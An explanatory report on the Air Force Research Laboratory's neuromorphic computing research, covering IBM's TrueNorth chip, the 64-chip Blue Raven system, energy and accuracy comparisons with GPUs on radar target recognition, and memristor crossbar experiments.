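# The Air Force Research Laboratory's Neuromorphic Computing Work: IBM TrueNorth, Blue Raven and Memristors

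## How the TrueNorth chip works and why the Air Force wanted it

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) runs research and development for the US Air Force. Its Information Directorate, in Rome, New York, works on computing, communications and intelligence processing. Starting in 2014, the directorate bought and tested TrueNorth, an IBM neuromorphic chip, meaning one whose design borrows from the brain. In July 2018 it unveiled Blue Raven, a machine IBM had built for it with 64 TrueNorth chips. The directorate also supported research on memristors, devices that can store a number as an electrical resistance. AFRL contracts later partly funded NorthPole, IBM's successor to TrueNorth.

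### Too much data, too little power

Aircraft sensors produce more data than the computers on board can handle. AFRL told Defense Daily, for *Drone Likely First to Receive Neuromorphic Computing Under U.S. Air Force Effort*, that current technology and humans "cannot keep up with the deluge of data". Sending all the data to the ground is unreliable because a drone can lose its communications link. *Agile Condor* (Barnell and Raymond, 2015), a set of AFRL slides about a computer in a pod under a drone's wing or body, plans for a drone that loses both that link and GPS and must navigate and recognise threats alone.

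The obstacle is size, weight and power (SWaP), which limit any computer that an aircraft, vehicle or soldier has to carry. The pod in the slides would deliver 5 to 10 trillion calculations per second and draw 400 to 500 watts. Barnell and Raymond listed more efficient onboard computing among their research needs, and expected 17 small TrueNorth boards in October or November 2015. On a planning slide made before the boards arrived, they hoped for 100 to 1,000 times more processing where size, weight and power are tight. AFRL had signed a $550,000 contract with IBM in 2014, becoming the chip's first paying customer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Air Force Tests IBM's Brain-Inspired Chip as an Aerial Tank Spotter* (2017).

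### The cost of moving data

A conventional computer stores its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) explains that this separation leaves processors idle most of the time, because they work much faster than memory can supply them with data. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. Designers usually reduce it with caches, which are small, fast memories beside the processor, but a cache's energy use grows in proportion to its size, so bigger caches are a poor solution when power is limited.

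This is a serious problem for neural networks, which are large sets of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each time a conventional machine uses a connection, it has to fetch the weight from memory, which takes time and energy.

TrueNorth instead spreads its memory among its processing units. Each core has 12.75 kilobytes of its own memory, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (Rajendran, Sebastian and colleagues, 2019). This memory holds the core's connections, settings and running totals. The weights stay in the core that uses them, and only short messages travel between cores. Images still have to come in from a camera or radar, and results still have to go out.

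The design came from SyNAPSE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). IBM and several universities won a SyNAPSE contract in 2008 and began building two prototype chips in 2010, each with 256 neurons, about as many as a worm has, according to Frazzoli's *IBM's neuromorphic initiative keeps heading TrueNorth* (2019). DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's work by the time the full chip appeared in August 2014, according to Scientific American's *Brain Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*. The military purpose was explicit from the start. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) put the chip's power draw below 100 milliwatts. In it, the programme manager, Gill Pratt, pointed to air vehicles with very limited power budgets and to troops who carry heavy batteries.

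### Inside the chip

A TrueNorth chip has 4,096 identical cores in a 64-by-64 array. Each core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons, and a 256-by-256 grid of synapses that can connect any line to any neuron. The chip therefore has 1,048,576 neurons and about 268 million synapses. IBM counts in binary millions (units of 1,048,576), so it gives these totals as one million and 256 million.

The chip runs in time steps called ticks, normally one millisecond long. During a tick, one-bit pulses called spikes arrive on some of a core's input lines. The core updates the running total of each of its 256 neurons, and any neuron whose total reaches its threshold sends out a spike. That spike travels as a small packet addressed to one input line on one core, which may be anywhere on the chip or on a neighbouring chip. It takes effect 1 to 15 ticks later, depending on a programmable delay. The input line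 then feeds every neuron whose crossing point with it is switched on, so a single packet can serve up to 256 connections.

The tick is the only timing signal that the whole chip shares. Within each tick, the network passes spikes along as they occur, without waiting for a central clock, and parts of the chip with few spikes do little work. Engineers call this event-driven operation. Rajendran and colleagues give the energy used as 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each spike that crosses a synapse.

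Diehl, Pedroni and colleagues (2016), in *TrueHappiness*, a project that ran a language task on the chip, set out the update of a neuron in three steps: add the inputs, add the leak, compare with the threshold. The two additions together give

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + L + \sum_{i=1}^{256} s_{g(i)}\, b_i\, x_i$$

where

- $V_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{new}}$ are the neuron's running totals before and after the tick's additions;
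- $x_i$ is 1 if a spike arrives on input line $i$ at that tick, and 0 if not;
- $b_i$ is 1 if the crossing point between line $i$ and the neuron is on, and 0 if it is off;
- $g(i)$ is the type of line $i$, a label from 1 to 4;
- $s_{g(i)}$ is the strength that the neuron assigns to lines of that type, a whole number from −255 to 255;
- $L$ is the leak, a fixed whole number, positive or negative, that the neuron adds at every tick.

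If $V_{\text{new}}$ is at least the threshold $\theta$, the neuron spikes and either subtracts $\theta$ from its total or resets the total to zero, depending on its setting.

For example, a neuron might have three active lines, A, B and C, of types 1, 2 and 3. Its strengths for those types are +3, +2 and −2. Its leak is −1, its threshold is 5, and it starts from zero.

| Tick | Spikes arrive on | New total | Output | Total carried forward |
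|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 | none | 2 |
| 2 | A and C | 2 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 2 | none | 2 |
| 3 | A and B | 2 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 6 | spike | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| 4 | none | 1 − 1 = 0 | none | 0 |

Since $x_i$ and $b_i$ are single bits, the circuit needs no multiplier and either adds a strength or skips it. The tradeoff is that strengths can only be set coarsely, because a neuron has four of them to spread over 256 lines, and a line has the same type for every neuron in its core.

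The example also shows that a TrueNorth "neuron" is just a running total with about two dozen settings. Each core has one neuron circuit that works through its 256 neurons in turn, as Rajendran and colleagues describe, so the chip does not have the one million physical neurons that MIT Technology Review reported. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, with perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 synapses each in the neocortex, and those synapses change with use. On the day of the launch, Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM team, wrote in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), "We have not built the brain, or any brain here." He described a computer that turns a stream of input spikes into a stream of output spikes.

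### Getting a network onto the chip

Training, or finding good weights from examples, happens on ordinary hardware. The usual method, backpropagation, measures the network's error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Such small changes require high-precision numbers, typically 32 bits, which TrueNorth lacks. IBM developed Eedn, short for energy-efficient deep neuromorphic networks, to address this problem. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) describes how Eedn imposes the chip's limits on a network from the start of training.

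Eedn restricts each weight to −1, 0 or +1. The training program also keeps a hidden high-precision number between −1 and 1 for each weight. Backpropagation adjusts this number, and the program rounds it to get the weight whenever it runs the network. To keep weights from switching back and forth too easily, the program changes a weight from 0 to +1 when the hidden number reaches 0.6, but returns it to 0 only when that number drops to 0.4.

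The one-bit output is a harder problem. A neuron in Eedn outputs 1 if its normalised input $r$ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The slope of that step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite, so backpropagation gets no usable signal. Esser and colleagues replaced this with a made-up slope, $\max(0,\,1-|r|)$, which is largest at the jump and falls to zero on either side. They also added a penalty for frequent spiking, because spikes use energy.

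On the chip, each three-valued weight takes two input lines, one with strength +1 and one with strength −1, and the software switches on one of the two crossing points or neither. A core with 256 lines can therefore receive only 128 distinct inputs, so Eedn divides each layer into groups small enough to fit. IBM's compiler turns the trained network into settings for cores, and a separate program assigns those cores to places on the chips. Placement matters most on machines with several chips. Brian Taba of IBM, in a guest post for Modha's *A Scale-up Synaptic Supercomputer (NS16e)* (2016), explained that if too many spikes cross between chips, some may miss the one-millisecond deadline, and the operator must then lengthen the tick or find a better placement.

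An Eedn network makes little use of spiking. Its neurons have a threshold of 1, reset to zero after a spike, and cannot fall below zero, so nothing carries over from one tick to the next. This lets the chip classify one image per tick, with successive images following each other through the layers, but it also makes Eedn a fairly conventional image-recognition network with one-bit signals. IBM fixed TrueNorth's specification in 2011, a year before such networks became popular again, and Eedn adapted the chip to a job it was not designed for.

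TrueNorth classified images quickly and on little power. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one chip processed 1,249 images per second on 204 milliwatts. Esser and colleagues combined speed measurements from one circuit board with power measurements from another, and the power figure covers only the chip. On an aircraft, the sensor, the conversion of images into spikes and the communication off the chip would also use power.

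### What low precision costs

The same chip classified 83.41% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 91.73% for the best comparable network without hardware limits. A network of 31,492 cores, nearly eight chips' worth, reached 89.32%, though IBM ran it in simulation because the hardware to join the chips was not ready. The gap was smaller on German traffic signs, with 96.50% on one chip and 99.46% for the best unrestricted method. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the task, as does the number of extra cores needed to recover it.

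Some of those cores only duplicate signals. A neuron can send its spikes to only one core, so a signal that two cores need has to come from two identical neurons.

AFRL researchers studied the trade-off between accuracy and core use early. Qing Wu and Mark Barnell of the directorate worked with a University of Pittsburgh group on *A New Learning Method for Inference Accuracy, Core Occupation, and Performance Co-optimization* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2016). The paper started from an older IBM method that treats a fractional weight as a probability, so a weight of 0.3 becomes a connection with a 30% chance of being on. The connections match the intended weights on average, but any single copy of the network is a random draw. A four-core network for recognizing handwritten digits scored 95.27% in ordinary software and 90.04% on TrueNorth. Averaging 16 copies raised the TrueNorth score to 94.63%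 but used 64 cores.

If a connection has strength $c$ and probability $p$ of being on, the variance of its weight is $c^2p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p=0.5$ and zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. To reduce this variance, they added a penalty during training that pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. With the penalty, a single copy of the network scored 92.78%, and five copies matched sixteen trained without it, using 20 cores instead of 64.

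In Hilltop Times' *'Brain-Like' supercomputers could enable better defense decision-making* (2017), Wu later said that the chip ran the same machine-learning algorithms with the "same accuracy, but with much less power dissipation". The results above show that it could come close to the same accuracy, but only with extra cores, a special training method, or both. Esser and colleagues thought Eedn was as easy to use as standard deep learning, but *Low Precision Policy Distillation with Application to Low-Power, Real-time Sensation-Cognition-Action Loop* (2018), which also used TrueNorth, called such networks "non-trivial to train". Massimiliano Versace of Boston University, who had worked on another part of the Pentagon contract behind the chip, told MIT Technology Review that price and ease of use were the two main things holding back specialised neuromorphic hardware.

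TrueNorth also cannot learn. The "Adaptive Plastic" in SyNAPSE's full name, Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics, refers to connections that change with experience, which TrueNorth lacks. In 2014 Modha said the team envisaged that ability for a later generation, and Intel's Loihi chip offered a form of it in 2018. TrueNorth only does inference, which means running an already trained network on new data. If a drone carrying the chip encountered a kind of vehicle that was missing from its training data, the chip could not learn to recognize it. Someone would have to retrain the network on conventional processors and load it again. Loading takes about 30 seconds on IBM's 16-chip board, according to Jun Sawada, another of Modha's guest writers, but retraining needs power-hungry hardware that the drone could not carry.

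## What AFRL measured on Blue Raven

### The machine

AFRL and IBM announced the 64-chip machine on 23 June 2017, about a year before AFRL unveiled it. IBM promised the equivalent of 64 million neurons and 16 billion synapses, with processors that would need "a mere 10 watts", according to insideHPC's *AFRL Taps IBM to Build Brain-Inspired AI Supercomputer*. AFRL could use the chips to run copies of one network on different data at the same time (data parallelism), or to run several different networks on the same data as an ensemble (model parallelism).

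IBM built the machine from its existing NS16e board, which carries 16 TrueNorth chips in a four-by-four grid. Spikes pass directly between neighbouring chips, so one board can run a single network of up to 16 million neurons. In Modha's *A Scale-Out Scale-up Synaptic Supercomputer (NS16e-4)* (2017), Bill Risk and other IBM staff explained that the new machine would hold four of these systems in parallel, and that AFRL could remove any one and use it alone. Blue Raven was therefore closer to four 16-million-neuron computers in one box than to a single 64-million-neuron computer.

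Its totals follow from the layout of the chip:

- 64 chips × 4,096 cores = 262,144 cores
- 262,144 cores × 256 neurons = 67,108,864 neurons
- 67,108,864 neurons × 256 input lines = 17,179,869,184 synapses

*Low Power Computing and Simultaneous Multi-Int processing* (Barnell and Cicotta, 2019), a set of slides by AFRL's manager for Blue Raven and a colleague from the company SRC, lists the same numbers in its specification table. They are slightly high. Filipp Akopyan of IBM, writing on Modha's blog in 2016, counted 4,092 usable cores per chip, which would lower the total by about 65,000 neurons.

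The rest of the machine was conventional. A server with two ten-core processors and 256 gigabytes of memory sent data to the boards. It also held two Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics processing units (GPUs) for training networks. GPUs do many calculations at once and are the usual hardware for neural networks.

AFRL dated Blue Raven's unveiling to 19 July 2018, while Barnell and Cicotta dated its delivery to August 2018. The later date may refer to formal acceptance, or one of the dates may be a mistake. AFRL called Blue Raven the world's largest "neuromorphic digital synaptic super computer". IBM called it "the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built" in Modha's *IEEE Computer Cover Feature* (2019). "Neurosynaptic" is IBM's own word for TrueNorth, so IBM's claim comes close to meaning that Blue Raven was the largest TrueNorth machine.

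Blue Raven was meant to stay in the laboratory, where researchers could develop software that smaller TrueNorth systems might later run in the air. Feldman (2017), in *Air Force Enlists IBM Research to Build Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, pointed out that a rack-mounted system would not suit a drone. AFRL expected to demonstrate an airborne target-recognition program by 2019, according to Avionics (2018). Jeremy O'Brien, a computer scientist at the directorate, told Avionics that the machine used up to 100 times less energy on machine-learning algorithms. The article does not name the algorithms or the hardware he was comparing it with.

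### The two-sensor test

Barnell and Cicotta presented their test in September 2019. It used one of the four boards, on which eight chips classified radar images while the other eight classified optical images. The radar images came from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles. This type of radar builds a picture of the ground by combining echoes collected along a flight path. The optical images were overhead views from the US Geological Survey (USGS).

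Each chip ran its own complete network, which the team had trained with Eedn. They arranged the networks on the board so that spikes from one sensor's data did not have to cross chips working on the other sensor's data.

Each group of eight chips classified 8,000 small image crops per second, for a total of 16,000. This is the expected speed for Eedn networks, since 16 chips each processing one image per millisecond tick would process 16,000 per second. The test was useful because it showed that the board could move images in and results out fast enough to keep all 16 chips at that pace while handling two kinds of data.

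IBM designed the NS16e mainly to run networks too large for one chip, but every network in this test fit on a single chip. Sixteen separate chips could have done the same work, given a way to send them data. IBM had improved accuracy on TrueNorth by using larger networks, so testing one network across all 16 chips would have shown more about what Blue Raven added.

A full USGS tile of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels took three seconds to process. At 8,000 crops per second, that is 24,000 crops, or about one for every 32-by-32-pixel block of the tile. The reported accuracy on the optical data was 99%. If that accuracy held across a whole tile, the chips would get about 240 crops wrong.

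How serious that would be depends on the kind of error. On imagery that is mostly empty ground, a classifier could be 99% accurate and still miss most of the vehicles. To judge this, readers would need precision (the share of reported vehicles that are real) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the classifier reports), but AFRL had not cleared those figures or the radar accuracy for public release.

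There is also some doubt about which task the 99% refers to. Barnell and Cicotta described the radar network as choosing between two classes and the optical network as choosing among 26. Two slides earlier, however, they described the optical training images as showing scenes "with and without vehicles", which sounds like a two-class task. An earlier AFRL demonstration had used 26 classes of radar target, so the two labels may have been swapped on the slide. If so, the 99% is for telling a vehicle from bare ground, which is much easier than sorting images into 26 types.

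Radar images went through an extra stage, in which software filtered each image and applied a threshold to find likely targets. TrueNorth then classified only those targets, so the time per image varied with the number of detections. The slides don't show where the first stage ran. It most likely ran on the server's ordinary processors, in which case the power figures below exclude it.

### How much energy it used

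Barnell and Cicotta gave the efficiency as 1,066 inferences per watt, next to a figure of 5.5 watts for the 16 chips in the worst case. The two do not belong together. A watt is a joule per second, so dividing classifications per second by watts gives classifications per joule:

$$\frac{16{,}000 \text{ per second}}{5.5 \text{ W}} \approx 2{,}909 \text{ per joule} \qquad\qquad \frac{16{,}000 \text{ per second}}{1{,}066 \text{ per joule}} \approx 15 \text{ W}$$

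The published efficiency therefore implies 15 watts, the power of the whole board. Barnell and colleagues confirmed this in *Demonstrating Advanced Machine Learning and Neuromorphic Computing Using IBM's NS16e* (2020), reporting that the board never used more than 15 watts and that the chips accounted for less than 5 of them. One classification used 0.34 millijoules (thousandths of a joule) counting only the chips, at 5.5 watts, and 0.94 counting the whole board. To its credit, AFRL based its headline efficiency on the less favorable whole-board figure.

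Nearly two thirds of the board's power went to parts other than TrueNorth. Akopyan's description of the NS16e includes voltage regulators, circuits that expand the chips' data ports, and a programmable chip that carries data between the host computer and the TrueNorth grid. A board designed for an aircraft could omit some but not all of these parts.

The same distinction explains most of the disagreement among the published power figures for Blue Raven.

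| Figure | Date | What it covers | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 W | June 2017 | The 64 processors, before delivery | 0.16 |
| 40 W | July 2018 | "Blue Raven", with no breakdown | 0.63 |
| Under 60 W | September 2019 | Four complete boards | Under 0.94 |

IBM's 10 watts was a projection, exactly four times the 2.5 watts that R&D World reported for an earlier 16-chip system. In the 2019 test, 16 chips drew up to 5.5 watts, more than double the earlier figure. At that rate, 64 chips would draw about 22 watts. TrueNorth's power rises with activity. An IBM post that appears alongside Modha's *Six TrueNorth Algorithms & Applications by IBM and Partners at WCCI* (2016) put Eedn networks at 25 to 275 milliwatts per chip. At 5.5 watts, the chips in AFRL's test averaged about 340 milliwatts each, so IBM probably assumed a lighter load in its announcement.

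The 40-watt figure is harder to explain. It is too high for the chips alone but lower than the 60 watts that four boards would draw at 15 watts each. It might be what the boards draw under a lighter load, but AFRL did not say how it arrived at the number.

All three figures appear to exclude the server, which has two processors and two GPUs, and therefore to exclude training. Training can happen on the ground, so leaving it out is reasonable for an aircraft. Leaving out the server is less reasonable, because some computer on board would have to cut images into crops, look for candidate targets in the radar data and act on the results.

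### Comparisons with conventional chips

Barnell and Cicotta did not report how a GPU performed on their two-sensor task, so their test cannot show how much energy TrueNorth saved. The best evidence for that is AFRL's earlier work, in which Qing Wu, the project's principal computer scientist, compared TrueNorth with Nvidia's small processors for mobile devices.

*Binary Image Classification Using a Neurosynaptic Processor*, by Murphy, Renz and Wu, is the most fully documented comparison. It compares a single TrueNorth chip on IBM's NS1e development board with an Nvidia Jetson TK1. Murphy, Renz and Wu trained networks to decide whether a photograph showed a ship, using about 12,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. TrueNorth ran IBM's older, probability-based kind of network, not Eedn.

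Murphy and colleagues compared the two by active energy:

$$E_A = t\,(P_{\text{total}} - P_{\text{idle}})$$

Here $t$ is the time to classify one image, $P_{\text{total}}$ is the board's power while working and $P_{\text{idle}}$ is its power while idle. They subtracted idle power because both were development boards, full of parts that a finished product would not need. The TrueNorth board idled at 3.7 watts and the Jetson at 3.0. Adding that power back gives the last column of this table.

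| Network | Accuracy | Time per image | Active energy | Energy with idle power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, original | 89% | 29 ms | 107 mJ | 194 mJ |
| Jetson, trimmed | 87% | 18 ms | 38 mJ | 92 mJ |
| TrueNorth, most accurate | 82% | 13 ms | 4.2 mJ | 52 mJ |

Murphy and colleagues concluded that TrueNorth used over ten times less active energy than the Jetson. The ratio is about 26 against the original Jetson network, but only 9 against the trimmed network, which was two points less accurate. With idle power included, the ratio falls below 2. TrueNorth also made noticeably more mistakes.

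An aircraft has to power the whole board, so idle power matters in practice, even though it is not a fair measure of the chip itself. The TrueNorth network used only 158 of the chip's 4,096 cores, leaving most of its capacity free. The result also depends heavily on how much effort goes into optimizing the Jetson's network, since trimming alone cut the Jetson's active energy by almost two thirds.

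TrueNorth did better in Wu's next test, which used radar images of ten classes of vehicle from the MSTAR dataset, including T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers and bulldozers. The comparison was with a newer Nvidia board, the Jetson TX-1. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2017 that both systems reached about 95% accuracy and that TrueNorth used between a 20th and a 30th of the power. *An energy-efficient embedded implementation for target recognition in SAR imageries* (Renz and Wu, 2017) gave the formal result as 95% accuracy at 1,000 images per second, with at least 20 times less energy per image than a conventional embedded processor.

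AFRL's slides on this contest repeat the formula for active energy, so the 20-fold saving probably excludes idle power too. The slides are from *Nanocomputing, Neuromorphic Computing and Quantum Information Science Technologies* (Hayduk, 2021), a talk by the directorate's deputy director that reused older material.

The same talk contains AFRL's most favourable comparison, from a Defense Department demonstration with 26 classes of radar target. Sixteen TrueNorth chips classified 16,000 images per second on 5 watts, while an Nvidia mobile GPU classified 700 per second on 50 watts. That works out to 0.31 millijoules per image for TrueNorth and 71 for the GPU, nearly 230 times as much. Both scored 98% on cropped images of single targets and 90% on full radar frames, where a system also has to find the targets.

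That ratio almost certainly compares the TrueNorth chips alone with a larger part of the GPU system. Five watts is about what 16 chips draw without their boards. A neighbouring slide in Hayduk's talk suggests that the demonstration used IBM's NS1e-16, a set of 16 single-chip boards. At the idle power that Murphy and colleagues measured, those boards would add 59 watts, and the ratio would drop to about 18. If the more compact NS16e ran at the same speed on 15 watts, the ratio would be about 76. An advantage of that size would still matter a great deal on a drone, provided the GPU was running a network also tuned for efficiency, but the slides do not describe the GPU's network.

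Chris Cicotta also worked on *SAR object classification implementation for embedded platforms* (Capraro, Majumder and colleagues, 2019), which describes a way to shrink radar classifiers for TrueNorth and for ordinary embedded chips. The researchers trained several very small networks for each class of object, averaged the outputs within each class and chose the class with the highest average. This gave 91% to 99% accuracy on three datasets. It also took almost ten times fewer operations than SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, and conventional hardware could benefit from the same reduction.

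### How hard the radar task was

MSTAR is a fairly easy test. In its standard form, a network trains on radar images taken at an angle of 17 degrees, then identifies the same types of vehicle in images taken at 15 degrees. A drone would see vehicles from other angles, partly hidden or in unfamiliar surroundings.

Vineyard, Aimone and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories tested TrueNorth on a harder task in *Spiking Neural Approaches to SAR ATR* (2022). They used a dataset called SAMPLE, in which the training images are computer simulations and the test images are real radar measurements. This is closer to a military problem, because an air force may have no radar images of an adversary's newest vehicle and have to simulate them. TrueNorth scored 82.9%, compared with the 95.67% on MSTAR that they cited from Renz and Wu. The network used 4,042 cores, nearly the whole chip, and would draw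 an estimated 148 milliwatts.

Most of that drop came from the harder data. Three conventional networks that Vineyard and colleagues tested fell from 97–99% on MSTAR to 81–89% on SAMPLE, so TrueNorth's score was within the ordinary range. The chip was a reasonable match for conventional hardware on both datasets. But AFRL's scores in the high nineties are weak evidence of how any classifier, on any chip, would have performed over a real battlefield.

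### From TrueNorth to Loihi

AFRL's clearest measurements of TrueNorth were for target recognition, but it tried other uses too. Wu worked with Syracuse University on probabilistic inference, which calculates how likely different explanations are given uncertain evidence, and Hayduk's slides mention anomaly detection.

The directorate did not expect to use the chip for long. A slide in Hayduk's talk with the words "End of TrueNorth Roadmap" describes TrueNorth as a first-generation research processor and lists its faults: limited input bandwidth, chip area spent on redundant experimental circuits, a fixed size that users could not adapt, and no provision for the temperatures and radiation of operational use. Its author urged AFRL to keep innovating and avoid "dwelling on supporting a research chip". Another slide in the same group lists the 64-chip machine as still due in June 2018, so AFRL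 had probably reached this view before Blue Raven arrived.

By September 2020 Barnell's group was working with Loihi, a chip made by IBM's competitor Intel. *Target Classification in Synthetic Aperture Radar and Optical Imagery* (Barnell, Raymond and colleagues, 2020) applied Loihi to the same pairing of radar and optical images. Describing the field at that time, Intel researchers Davies, Wild and colleagues wrote that until recently very few published results had shown neuromorphic chips to have measurable computational value, and they credited Loihi with changing this.

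## Memristor devices built and tested for AFRL

AFRL's memristor research ran alongside its TrueNorth work but produced separate hardware. TrueNorth and Blue Raven contain no memristors and implement their synapses in ordinary silicon circuits. Hayduk's slides put memristors in the "far-term" part of AFRL's plans, after conventional digital chips.

### Multiplying with a grid of memristors

A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it in the past. Leon Chua proposed the idea in 1971, and interest grew after 2008, when Strukov and colleagues reported a physical example. In most of the devices AFRL funded, a strong enough voltage forms or breaks a thin conducting path through an insulating film. A weaker voltage reads the resistance without changing it, and the device keeps that resistance when the power is off.

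Engineers arrange memristors in a crossbar, a grid with one device wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. Each device stores a number as its conductance, which is the inverse of its resistance. To use the grid, they apply one voltage to each row. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals voltage times conductance. The currents that reach a column wire then add together, so

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

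where $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$, $G_{ij}$ is the conductance where row $i$ crosses column $j$, and $I_j$ is the current out of column $j$.

For example, a two-by-two grid might have 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.1 volts on row 2, with these conductances in microsiemens (µS, millionths of an ampere per volt):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 V) | 500 | 200 |
| Row 2 (0.1 V) | 300 | 400 |
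| Current out | 0.2 × 500 + 0.1 × 300 = 130 µA | 0.2 × 200 + 0.1 × 400 = 80 µA |

The two currents are the product of the voltage vector and the conductance matrix. A larger grid takes no more steps, because all the currents flow at once. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with two memristors and subtract one current from the other.

Much of a neural network's computation is this multiplication, and a crossbar does it without fetching weights from memory. Hayduk's slides give two other advantages. Memristors could store data more densely, with six bits in the area of one transistor, while ordinary digital memory needs six transistors for one bit. They could also allow learning on the chip, which TrueNorth could not do. A voltage pulse can change a memristor's conductance in place, so a network could in principle adjust its own weights in the field.

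The density claim depends on setting each device accurately to one of 64 levels. Much of the later research examined whether real devices could do that.

### AFRL's early devices, 2011 to 2014

Pino (2011), in *Memristor-Based Neural Network Fabricated, Characterized*, announced a network of 100 memristor synapses that AFRL had developed with Boise State University. Boise State made the chips from selenium compounds, a type of chalcogenide, and the two groups measured them. They set each device individually to three different resistances. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Neuromorphic Computing for Very Large Test and Evaluation Data Analysis* (2014) gives the usable range as roughly 4,000 to 2 million ohms. The researchers could therefore write to all 100 synapses, but neither account describes the network recognizing a pattern or doing any other task.

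Designing bigger circuits also required equations for how a memristor behaves. A simple published model treats the device as a conducting part and an insulating part in series, with a boundary that moves as current flows:

$$M(w) = \frac{w}{D}R_{\text{on}} + \left(1-\frac{w}{D}\right)R_{\text{off}}$$

Here $M$ is the resistance, $D$ is the length of the device, $w$ is the length of its conducting part, and $R_{\text{on}}$ and $R_{\text{off}}$ are its lowest and highest resistances. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Foundations of Neuromorphic Computing* (2013) compared this model and a more elaborate one with Boise State's measurements, and neither fitted. The real devices switched sharply at about −0.35 and 0.2 volts. AFRL's replacement model keeps the resistance constant between those thresholds and changes it exponentially outside them. It matched the data well, but it had eight adjustable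 parameters and was compared with a curve measured at one voltage and one frequency. Predicting a device's behaviour under new conditions would have been a harder test.

AFRL also made its own memristors by growing copper oxide on a copper wafer and adding aluminium contacts. The devices typically switched at under 3 volts and 20 milliamps, which the researchers considered acceptable for use with conventional circuits. At those limits, however, one device would draw 60 milliwatts while switching, about as much as a whole TrueNorth chip running a small workload.

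The laboratory's working circuits were tiny. One had an input neuron, a single memristor synapse and an output neuron. When its output differed from the desired signal, the circuit corrected itself by sending a pulse to the memristor, and it kept the new setting with the power off. Another was a logic gate that stored its output for each combination of inputs in a separate memristor. A gate with two inputs needed four memristors, but the team had trouble finding enough that worked and reported results with one memristor. The team then checked its whole stock by hand and built a sturdier board for further experiments.

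The same 2014 report shows how far memristors lagged behind silicon. AFRL had also bought a set of conventional neural-network chips from CogniMem, with 102,400 hardware neurons. Communication delays and power problems limited the researchers to 40,960 neurons, but the chips still sorted 262,144 wind-tunnel records in about 9 minutes on less than 12 watts. A server with two Intel processors took 29 minutes and used 692 watts, by AFRL's estimate.

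### The Massachusetts crossbars

The University of Massachusetts Amherst built much larger grids under an AFRL agreement that ran from January 2015 to March 2018. The project's final report is *Memristor Crossbar Arrays for Analog and Neuromorphic Computing* (AFRL, 2018). The biggest had 128 rows and 64 columns, or 8,192 hafnium oxide memristors. The team stopped at that size because its test equipment could make only 388 electrical contacts.

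Each memristor sat on its own transistor. In a grid without transistors, current can also flow through neighbouring devices along "sneak paths", which make it hard to program one memristor without disturbing others. These paths usually limited grids of this kind of memristor to less than 32 by 32. The transistors let the team isolate one device while programming it, then connect the whole grid for computing. They also limited the current during programming, which made the final conductance more accurate. The design takes up more chip area because every memristor needs a transistor.

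In one test, 18 of the 8,192 devices were stuck, for a yield of 99.8%. The team programmed the rest by writing a value, reading it back and correcting it. The errors had a standard deviation of 6 µS over a range of 100 to 900 µS. Allowing 6 µS on either side of each level gives about 66 levels, which supports the team's figure of 64, or six bits. That figure leaves out a small number of "sticky" cells with larger errors. Individual readings fluctuated slightly, but the devices showed no detectable drift over 6.4 hours of repeated reading, a much shorter time than a drone would need to store a network.

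The team then trained a network on the grid itself to recognize handwritten digits. The network had 64 inputs, 54 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and used 7,992 memristors. The grid stored the weights and did the multiplications, while software simulated the neurons. After 80,000 training images, the network classified 91.71% of 10,000 new images correctly. The team had shrunk the digits to 8 by 8 pixels to fit the grid, which made some of them hard even for people to read.

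In this experiment 11% of the memristors were defective, far more than in the yield test. The report doesn't explain the difference. The two tests may have used different grids, or the devices may have worn out with use. Despite the defects, accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points below a simulation with ideal devices. Training on the hardware probably helped, because the working synapses could adjust to make up for the broken ones. This is an advantage over training a network elsewhere and copying the weights across.

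A second learning test used 5,184 physical memristors to balance a simulated pole on a simulated cart. Early attempts failed quickly, and later ones kept the pole up for an average of about 166 time steps.

The project's energy figure also comes from a simulation. The team calculated that the grid would use 13.7 milliwatts and, if it could be read in 10 nanoseconds, perform about 120 trillion operations per second per watt. That was 17 times the efficiency of a specialized digital chip. The estimate covers only the grid, not the amplifiers that read the columns or any circuits that convert the results to digital form.

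Hayduk's slides compare TrueNorth with the Massachusetts grid and a conventional chip from Duke University. All three reach about 97% accuracy on an unnamed task.

| System | Power | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 5.1 mW | 2,000 ns | 10.2 nJ |
| Memristor grid with Duke chip | 37.6 mW | 100 ns | 3.8 nJ |
| The same, with 10 times the resistance and speed | 16.2 mW | 10 ns | 0.16 nJ |

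The first memristor system uses a little over a third of TrueNorth's energy. The much larger saving in the last row appears to be a projection for improved devices. The TrueNorth row is also puzzling, because TrueNorth normally classifies one image per millisecond, and a rate of one every 2,000 nanoseconds would take 500 copies of the network running in parallel. The slide does not show which of its numbers were measured, so it is weak evidence that memristors had overtaken TrueNorth.

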